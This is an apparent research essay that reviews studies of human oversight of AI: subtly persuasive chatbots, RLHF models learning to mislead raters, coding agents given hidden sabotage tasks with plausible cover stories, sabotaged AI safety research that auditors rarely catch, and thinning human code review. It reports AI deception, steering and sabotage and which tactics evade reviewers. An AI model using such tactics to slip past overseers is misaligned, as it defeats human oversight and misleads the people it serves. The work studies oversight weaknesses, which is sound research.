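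People can feel in control while an assistant steers them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) observed people writing with an opinionated assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The manager with the bid summary is in the same position.

People can leave a slant in a text even when their task is to correct it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examined slants that nobody had introduced on purpose. In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and a model then wrote a paragraph for them. They were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very slightly.

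Other people then read these paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, than the same writers seemed in paragraphs they had composed themselves. The writers had said they wouldn't want to appear more extreme. In a follow-up study, explicit warnings about such distortions didn't lead people to edit more.

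These writers were ideal reviewers in one respect, because they knew their own opinions better than anyone else did. But a shift of 4.5 points is very hard to see in a single paragraph, and it emerged only when Röttger and colleagues averaged the judgments of thousands of readers. A company could have the same difficulty with an assistant that slightly favors one supplier in every summary. No single summary would look wrong, but counting which supplier the summaries favored might reveal the bias.

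### What it costs to hide the steering

In the bookshop, the chatbot that hid its intent raised sponsored books' share of sales by about 14 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, compared with 34 for the openly persuasive one, a drop of about 60%. The composite detection score, also measured against the neutral chatbot, fell by about the same proportion, from 14.3 points to 5.9. Using the subtle chatbot on more people to sell the same number of sponsored books would therefore have done very little to avoid notice.

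The differences in wording that Salvi and colleagues measured accounted for more than 90% of the gap in sales between the openly persuasive chatbot and the subtle one. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, while the subtle one wrote 29 more. The subtle chatbot also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes less often, and it largely avoided giving the other books flat descriptions that offered no reason to read them.

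The way the chatbot described the other books seems to have mattered most. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot attached more caveats to the alternatives or described them more flatly. This is only a correlation, since the models decided when to use each technique. If it reflects cause and effect, reviewers looking for steering should look closely at the options an output recommends against. They may mistake a lukewarm description of one supplier for a fair assessment, even if they easily discount praise for another.

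An earlier experiment also suggested that steering has less influence when it is hidden. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), people made fictional business decisions that involved more information than they could absorb without an AI model. Some models pushed them toward the wrong decision, with varying aggressiveness, while a control model didn't push them toward any decision. Only the most aggressive model significantly reduced the share of correct decisions, and it also made people more suspicious.

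Many participants noticed the attempt to steer them or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted the advice without question. Anthropic describes the experiment as small, so it may have missed an effect from the subtler models. The models Anthropic tested, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

Two experiments don't establish a general rule, and there are reasons to expect that hiding the steering would weaken its effect less elsewhere. The models in both had instructions to be subtle but no information about what people would find suspicious. Someone who could test different versions on real readers would need to drop only the techniques that readers noticed. The bookshop also kept the other books on the screen, whereas a summary can leave something out, like the price clause in the bid example. The opinion built into the 2023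 writing assistant was barely hidden, yet it had a large effect and went mostly unnoticed.

A low detection rate per person offers less protection to someone who has to steer many people. If 20 managers each use the subtle chatbot once, and 14.6% of such users report bias, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 96%. With the neutral chatbot the chance would still be about 87%, so one complaint is weak evidence of steering. Comparing what people complain about would be more useful. Those who reported bias named a sponsored book 68% of the time with the subtle chatbot and 38% of the time with the neutral one. Each person in the experiment saw different sponsored books, but a supplier who tampered with an assistant would want it to favor the same company every time, so correct complaints would all name that company.

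### Raters with three to ten minutes per answer

Shoppers and writers are a poor substitute for reviewers. Most had no professional knowledge of the subject, no duty to check anything and little to lose, and they did only one short task. Having no duty to check probably made their detection rates lower than reviewers' would be. Other differences probably made the rates higher. Everyone who talked to a persuasive chatbot encountered steering, usually several times, whereas a reviewer might see one steered output in a thousand, and no participant was tired from a long queue. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

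*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to real review, because its participants had to find wrong answers and earned more for correct judgments. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models. A scoring system that imitates human judgments rates a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common, including any wrong ones that people tend to approve.

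Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer came with an argument for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so raters could check only parts of them. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

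The paper calls it a "false positive" when a rater accepts a wrong answer. In the terms used here that is a miss, because the wrong answer is what the rater should catch. All three comparisons showed more misses after training:

| | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scoring system built from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
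| Questions, scoring system built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first comparison, the raters misjudged 58.5% of answers, right and wrong combined, after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. Reviewers put in at least as much effort after training. The raters used the full three minutes per question both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

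Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model sometimes invented evidence that made no sense, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments stayed consistent. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some of them passed every test the rater wrote. The code also became harder to read, which left raters more dependent on those tests. A model trained with a scoring system that had access to the right answers misled people far less often, so the scoring seems to matter more than the training method.

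Theory predicts this selection effect. For the questions, the detection rate fell from 53–59% to 30–35%.

But the training was less ordinary than the paper suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs. In the question task, the scoring system wasn't given the passage, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The model was given only about the first tenth of an average passage, which in nearly nine out of ten cases wasn't enough to work out the right answer. Training therefore rewarded sounding right much more than trying to be right.

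Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for one of the three comparisons, the one with general preferences. They gave both the model and the scoring system the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before it answered. The share of correct answers then rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped a lot, but training still didn't reduce it the way it had in the original setup. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. The program task had milder flaws of the same kind, such as cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun it with corrections.

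The original team replied that the scoring system's blindness was deliberate, meant to imitate graders who don't have time to read a long article. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it, and a company training a model would normally try to avoid it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models this misleading.

The study is better evidence about the raters than about the training. The critics reran only the training, with no human raters, so their results don't contradict the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. A model rewarded for sounding right, whether or not it is right, is quite a good stand-in for a deliberately steered one. The exact figures may not apply in other settings, because there were only ten programmers and the models were small and from 2023. Errors were also common, unlike in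 most real review, and the raters still missed most of the trained model's wrong answers to the questions.

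## Experiments with developers and research auditors

A software developer working with an AI agent is mainly trying to finish a program, and checking the agent is a side task. Two studies from 2026 measured how often developers in this position notice that something is wrong. In a third study, reviewing was the only task. Reviewers had an hour and a half per case and knew that each case had an even chance of being bad.

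### One dangerous command per session

Before Anthropic made an automated check the default in its coding agent, it compared the check with human approval. Through a research firm it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it never ran anything harmful.)

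Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

A clearly dangerous command is an obvious violation, not a steered output, so the experiment mostly measures whether people read the prompt and care enough to refuse. Someone who approves a command that looks dangerous is unlikely to catch one that looks harmless, so 13.6% is probably too high an estimate of how often people would catch steered requests under the same conditions.

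The study is also the most direct measurement so far of how volume affects people reviewing AI actions. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop of roughly 70%. Mackworth's clock watchers lost only about a tenth of their detections after half an hour. If the testers' ability to recognize a dangerous command stayed the same, their criterion rose by about 0.7. As in the laboratory, this rise may reflect a reasonable response to a long run of harmless prompts as much as fatigue.

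It isn't certain that the prompts caused the drop, because Anthropic doesn't say how the position of the dangerous command was chosen. If the position was random, testers who met the command early and late should have been alike in other ways. But if the command appeared after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the fastest to click, and they might have missed it even if it had come earlier. Anthropic also doesn't give the group sizes. If there were only two groups, the average of 13.6% implies about 300 testers in the later one, which is a large enough sample. If there was also a middle group, the 5% could be based on far fewer people.

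Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so d′ can't be calculated. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of the agent's permission prompts. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones, and the testers who had seen 50 prompts stopped only slightly more. The comparison is rough because the testers may not have refused prompts at the same rate as ordinary users.

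Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and some of the test conditions made human review look bad. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer with three weeks of unsaved work might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these testers still missed most of the commands.

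The 89% should also be read alongside a false alarm rate. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. The company wrote at the time that switching to the automated check was arguably a step backward for anyone who approved every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, since it measured how people typically approve commands, not how well they can review them when they try.

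The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, mainly those about attackers who plant instructions in material an agent reads.

Two other experiments suggest how much better people do when their only task is approving actions and bad requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. From this study, the table includes only the 34 participants who had to approve every action.

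| | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, plainest screen | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

People in the two smaller experiments did this well and quickly. The median decision took about 16 seconds with the plainest screen, and Yan's participants averaged about 8 seconds per action.

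The rarity of bad requests can't explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differed in the participants, the requests and what else people had to do. The requests in the smaller experiments were generally harder to recognize as bad, which makes the testers' 13.6% look even worse. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked it. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and counting that as a missed problem seems harsh. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

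### What approval rates in daily use can show

People who use Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes up less often and determines the next hour of work, so people read it carefully. But they may reject a plan because they want something else built, so we can't infer from the 39% rate whether they would notice a plan that someone had steered.

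The 97% also leaves out many decisions, because people can switch off the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route when an action is refused, so a developer who objects to the action's purpose may have to refuse several times.

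Developers can oversee an agent without approving its every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval in about 20% of them, rising to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the work and step in when needed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Developers can notice these problems as they work, but a steered output would give them no such reason to step in.

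Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the controlled study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky projects. A model also graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which may not be comparable between the two modes.

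### Five hours with a sabotaging agent

A developer who approves a bad command in two seconds might still catch the damage later, when reading or running the finished code. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gave its more than 100 participants that chance. Each worked for about five hours with a coding agent on a single large task designed to resemble real work. Each agent ran on one of four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had a hidden side task of sabotaging the project.

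Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. If exactly 100 people took part, the 95% confidence interval for the share who did detect it would be about 3% to 12%, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky or unlucky participants. The developers' feedback suggested that they missed the sabotage because they did very little code review, trusted the agent too much and found its cover story plausible.

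The 94% figure doesn't separate people who never opened the code from people who saw something odd but accepted the agent's explanation. More reading time would help the first group far more than the second.

In one condition, a safety monitor warned participants about the malicious code, and 56% accepted it anyway. The monitor made the sabotage less successful, and its warnings showed participants where to look, so they didn't have to spot the problem themselves. The abstract doesn't report how many people were in this condition. If there were 25, 56% would be 14 of them, with a confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. The result therefore doesn't establish that most developers would ignore such warnings, but it suggests that at least a large minority would.

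The abstract gives no false alarm rate for either the monitor or the developers. If false warnings were common, participants may have learned to dismiss them, like the doctors in Stockholm.

### Ninety minutes per research project

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors who had every reason to look for sabotage. The study came mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A human researcher, standing in for a capable AI system, carried out ten research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, each of a single version.

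The auditors knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage. They had a definition of sabotage with examples, the final report, the code and results, and a log of the work. They could rerun the code, run new experiments with no limit on computing costs, and use any AI agent released by June 1, 2026. Nearly all of them also received two audits of the same project written by Claude Opus 4.8. They had 90 minutes to work, not counting time when an experiment or an AI agent was running. At the end, they estimated the probability of sabotage and made five guesses about what was wrong.

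The auditors' median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. The interval is wide because there were only ten research questions, so the auditors could have been fairly good or no better than chance. By average squared error, their estimates were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

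The next table shows what would happen if an organization investigated every project that an auditor rated above a given cutoff. The values in the last column come from Shenoy and colleagues' formula, assuming that only 1% of projects are sabotaged.

| Cutoff for a flag | Sabotaged projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Precision if 1% are sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1% |
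| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% | 1.1% |

At the 50% cutoff, auditing 10,000 projects would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones. It would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A flag would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to only 1.6%. Auditors who expected sabotage in 1 project out of 100 would presumably flag fewer projects, so they might raise fewer false alarms but also catch less sabotage. Auditors put the probability of sabotage at 90% or more in only two of the 104 audits. Both projects were sabotaged, but two cases are too few to show that very confident auditors can be trusted.

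The sabotaged versions contained 33 deliberate flaws, 17 of which were serious enough to distort the main conclusion. Across all audits, auditors had 155 chances to find a flaw. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly in 14 (9%) and not at all in 114 (74%). Sixteen of the 33 flaws went entirely unidentified. Auditors who found one serious flaw didn't reliably find the others. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly did, but none of them found the other two.

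More time helped only a little, if at all. AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 after 90 minutes, a gain well within chance. Auditors fully identified flaws in 22 of 155 opportunities at 30 minutes and 27 at 90 minutes. Their answers changed more than these totals suggest, because only 13 of the first 22 were still fully correct at the end. Inconsistent grading may explain some of the other nine, but some auditors probably had the right answer after 30 minutes and later abandoned it.

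Practice didn't clearly improve auditors' performance either, even though they learned the correct answer after every case. Self-reported experience in machine learning or AI safety didn't predict who did well, though only 15 people answered that questionnaire. Shenoy and colleagues still think auditors with more research experience might do much better. They didn't pay for correct answers, so some auditors may not have tried as hard as they could.

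One researcher did all the sabotage, already knowing the honest results and with no limit on thinking time. A real AI system attacking a new project might know less about what the results should be. But the researcher had to sabotage every assigned project, whereas a real attacker could wait for a good opportunity. No auditor found any flaw in the two attacks that the researcher had rated hardest to catch. However, the auditors were no less suspicious of these projects, and two cases are too few to establish how much choosing which projects to sabotage helps an attacker.

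### Combining auditors, and replacing them

Different auditors found different flaws. Shenoy and colleagues scored a full identification as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, then averaged the scores across the 33 flaws. A single auditor scored 21.9%, and two auditors together scored 33.9%. Each project had three to six audits, and combining all of them raised the score to 47.0%.

Splitting the time among several people also looked better than giving it all to one. On the serious flaws, three 30-minute reports together scored 39.0%, compared with 25.2% for a single 90-minute report. The researchers calculated this afterward from the checkpoints. The auditors also knew from the start that they had 90 minutes, and might have worked differently if told to finish in 30.

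All these combined scores make the generous assumption that someone can pick the correct diagnosis out of everyone's guesses. Among suggestions with a stated confidence, auditors of sabotaged projects made 64 that matched a real flaw and 195 that didn't. Their median confidence was 30% for the matching suggestions and 20% for the rest, with a lot of overlap. A team that combined three reports would therefore have more correct diagnoses but also more wrong ones to investigate.

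The best AI auditors probably did better than the people. On average, Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. Neither ran any experiments. There were so few projects that chance could explain the differences from the human scores, though only barely for the share of flaws identified. The human auditors also had to use older AI models, because these two came out after the June cutoff. If sabotage were rare, even auditors with the better scores would raise mostly false alarms. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were never fully identified by any person or model.

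The results for the AI audits that people received are harder to explain away. A single Claude Opus 4.8 audit scored 27.9% on the serious flaws, and the better diagnosis from each pair scored 38.2%. People who had such audits in hand, along with 90 minutes and the means to test them, scored 25.2%. So they must have passed over some correct diagnoses that were already in front of them. (In the first 11 audits people had only one AI report, made with a different prompt, but leaving those out raises the human score only to 26.5%.)

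### Not looking and not being able to tell

The approval study is mainly evidence of inattention. The automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, so there was usually enough information to recognize the danger. People in the smaller approval experiments stopped about half of the bad requests within seconds, even though those requests were less obvious than the commands. The testers could almost certainly have recognized most of the dangerous commands if they had read them with any suspicion.

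The research auditors failed mostly because they couldn't reliably tell which of the many odd things they found mattered. They were suspicious, had time and spent it on the evidence, but honest research also contains mistakes and questionable choices. In one sabotaged project, an auditor correctly identified the serious flaw but still put the probability of sabotage below 50%. That was reasonable, since a serious flaw can be accidental. Finding the flaw is enough for someone who only wants to correct the research, but someone deciding whether to keep trusting the AI system that produced it also needs to judge whether the flaw was deliberate.

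The developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* probably failed through both inattention and poor judgment. Most of what they reported is consistent with inattention, but the 56% who accepted the code after a warning had been told where to look. Some may not have read the warning, and others may have read it but found the agent more convincing than the monitor.

People can also pay close attention to a decision and still adopt the AI's opinion. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) analyze a dataset with an AI agent. At several points, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Neither option was wrong, so this doesn't measure missed errors. Afterward, the specialists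 remembered most of their decisions accurately, and over half felt that the final recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. But 77% gave the agent's arguments as their reasons for what they had chosen, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

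## Observations of content moderation, baggage screening and code review

Few of the people in the experiments so far were doing their ordinary jobs. The radiologists' ratings affected no patient, and Anthropic's testers weren't risking their own code. Working review queues involve real volume and real consequences, often over months or years. But their records usually lack a count of the bad items that got through, which the experiments provided.

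Researchers have partial substitutes for that number. Social media users complain about wrong decisions, undercover investigators carry mock weapons through airport checkpoints, and public software projects keep a record of who reviewed what.

### Moderators under a time target

Chatterjee, who led the study of Indian moderators with about 1,500 posts a shift, watched some of them work through screen sharing. The University of Queensland reports that they commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. They handled easy posts first and left complicated ones for later. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that removed flagged words or phrases, because that was quicker than judging the posts themselves.

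In most reviews of AI outputs, approving takes one click, while flagging may mean writing an explanation and waiting for a colleague, so a reviewer under the same time pressure would probably flag less. Steered outputs would be even less likely to be flagged because they also look like easy cases. However, interviews with 16 moderators can't show how many wrong decisions the time pressure caused.

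Volume may also affect what reviewers believe. People tend to find a claim more credible when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and moderators see the same false claims repeatedly. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, 199 professional moderators rated repeated headlines as 7.1% more likely to be accurate. As a remedy, the researchers tested asking people about accuracy the first time they saw a headline. If a company's assistant praised supplier A in every summary, its managers would see a claim repeated in much the same way, and a manager checking whether a summary is clear and complete may not consider whether the praise is deserved.

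### Complaints, reversals and AI suggestions

Platforms' own figures give a better picture of moderators' workload than of their errors. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report from the social network X. Users reported 66.9 million instances of hate speech in half a year, and X removed more than two million posts for it, 99.75% of them with human involvement. That is about three removals per hundred reports. The share of reported posts that broke the rules could be higher, because many people may report the same post and moderators may miss some violations. Even so, a queue that users have already filtered can apparently consist mostly of acceptable posts.

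The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how often they reverse a moderation decision after a complaint, but reversals are a poor measure of errors. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The owners of 30 wrongly removed posts complain, as do the owners of 50 rightly removed ones, and the platform decides all 80 complaints correctly. It then reverses 37.5% of the contested decisions and 3% of all removals, while the error rate for removals is 10%.

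Misses are even harder to see in such figures. A moderator's decision to leave up a harmful post can be reversed only if somebody recognizes the harm and objects. A manager who was satisfied with a steered summary would not complain about it.

Simulations with known answers give some idea of moderators' accuracy. Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate comments for a fictional news site, using 100 comments from an existing hate speech dataset. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, so people got at least a fifth of the decisions wrong even though the harm was mostly obvious from the text. For three of the groups, software hid which people a comment attacked, and for two of those a language model also softened the offensive phrases. Participants who saw altered comments rated the hatred as less severe, but their decisions were no less accurate, and those who read softened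 phrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. An AI system can therefore change how bad something seems to a reviewer without making the reviewer's decisions worse, at least when the changes aren't meant to mislead.

Moderators also work with suggestions from AI systems. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, gave 50 people real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People who judged alone showed five biases in favor of the more powerful side. Another group saw suggestions that were labeled as coming from AI but that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgments. The suggestions reduced most of the biases but introduced one and strengthened another. All the suggestions were meant to be good, so the experiment is evidence that moderators take up AI advice, but it didn't test whether they would reject bad advice.

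### Covert tests at US airports

Airport screeners work even faster than moderators. They often search an X-ray image in only about six seconds, while passengers in line worry about missing their flights (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). A screener can clear a bag or reject it, and may reject it just because its contents overlap too much to tell whether it is safe. A colleague then usually searches the rejected bag by hand.

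Undercover investigators test US airport checkpoints by trying to bring mock explosives and banned weapons through them. The best-known result is from *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report based on officials briefed on the results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the checkpoints, failed 67 of 70 tests, or about 95%. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 1% to 12%. In one test, an investigator set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

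The official results are secret, but Roth (2015) described his office's testing that year in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security. Auditors ran multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. They tested the checkpoint as a whole, and the failures involved faulty technology, faulty procedures and human error.

Peltier and Becker's paper on rare targets in visual search cites the ABC story for a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners and treats it as comparable to radiologists' misses. This is a mistake, because a checkpoint can fail a test before any person has had a chance to notice the item. If the machines raised an alarm for one hidden item in ten, and officers found half of the items behind those alarms, the checkpoint would fail 95% of its tests. A test of AI review that counted steered outputs reaching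 customers would have the same problem, because it would combine the reviewer's misses with those of the filter that selected which outputs the reviewer saw.

Little has been published since. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of 80% in a later round, but without the number of tests we can't tell whether screening had improved. The Inspector General's office (DHS OIG, 2017) mentioned weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures in its unclassified summary of the 2017 tests, but gave no failure rates. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) lists the same kinds of weakness for checked luggage.

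The people who could fix a problem don't always see the results either. Investigators in the latest checkpoint audit questioned whether the technology for finding threats in footwear was good enough for a 2025 rule letting passengers keep their shoes on, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The department limited one key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. In March 2026, four months after the final report, the Inspector General was still waiting for TSA to say whether it agreed. TSA also runs its own covert tests, but GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 audit for Congress, found that TSA had set no deadlines for dealing with the weaknesses those tests exposed.

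### Why covert tests differ from routine detection

Of this field evidence, covert tests most closely resemble steering, because testers hide the items on purpose. A passenger who forgets a pocketknife in a bag has not tried to conceal it. Screeners could catch nearly all such knives and still miss most of the test items, so a long list of confiscated knives is weak evidence of how well a checkpoint would stop an attacker.

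How hard the tests are depends on who carries them out. Fishel and colleagues recount that in 2013 TSA's head called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than real attackers. Tests by insiders may therefore be harder than real attacks, but Roth told Congress that the auditors who did his office's tests had no special knowledge or training. If the 67 failures come from those tests, as seems likely, expert concealment can't explain them.

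The screeners don't know when they are being tested, so these results are more realistic than those from experiments whose participants expect trouble. They also face real passengers and very rare threats, so the low-prevalence effect seen in the laboratory should apply. But because of secrecy, outsiders can't check whether detection was worse late in a shift or when the lines were long.

### A company that doubled its output

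Code review has the best records of what happens when AI increases the volume of work. In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

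By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried a label saying that AI had written them. Their number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Review also became thinner:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
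| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The percentages understate the change because the total tripled. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% of the total, so their number grew about ninefold. The number with a written comment from a person also grew, by about two thirds, but mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

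Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra work by approving changes quickly. We can't be certain, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But it would be surprising if reviewers had read twice as many changes, and larger ones, just as closely and found no more to say about them.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more careless with AI-written code than with other code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labeled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The overall load therefore seems to have made reviews thinner for AI-written and human-written changes alike.

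The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are mildly reassuring about unintentional errors that break something quickly, but they are almost no evidence about steering, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues also warn that these measures miss defects and maintenance problems that take longer to appear. The shift may also be smaller at other companies, since this one was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for coding tools.

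### Who reviews agents' code in public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Each project had at least 100 stars, a mark of popularity. Of the pull requests, 61.4% received no review of any kind. AI systems often reviewed the others alone, and by the study's counts a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests.

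That figure invites the conclusion that people wave AI-written code through. But the comparison with human-written code in the same projects is much less dramatic:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 29% | 35% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |

The high overall rate of unreviewed changes comes largely from the kind of project in which agents do most of their work. Still, a person's participation is weaker evidence of review when an agent wrote the change. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes in these shared projects were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% for human-written changes. The remaining comments include short notes like "thanks", so the study doesn't show how often anybody examined the code.

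(Later work has already garbled the headline number. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) gives 61.4% as the share of agents' pull requests without human review, when the share without human review is about 84%.)

Many of these changes are also merged too quickly for much reading. In a selected set of projects, 57.7% of the agents' accepted pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). A developer may have read the code as the agent wrote it, before the pull request existed, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code.

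Reviewers slow down for changes that look risky. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a median review time of 3.92 hours for accepted changes related to security and 0.11 hours, or under seven minutes, for the rest. These times include waiting. Taking extra care with security changes makes sense when errors are accidental, but someone who wanted to plant a weakness would have good reason to put it in a change that seemed unrelated to security.

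Flaws that get past code review can remain for a long time. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which 22.7% of the problems that agents introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. Automatic checking tools had found all of these problems, so a reviewer could have found them by running the same tools. A deliberate flaw would more likely be of a kind that such tools don't report.

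### Whether reviewers become less careful over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of reviews than in the first. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

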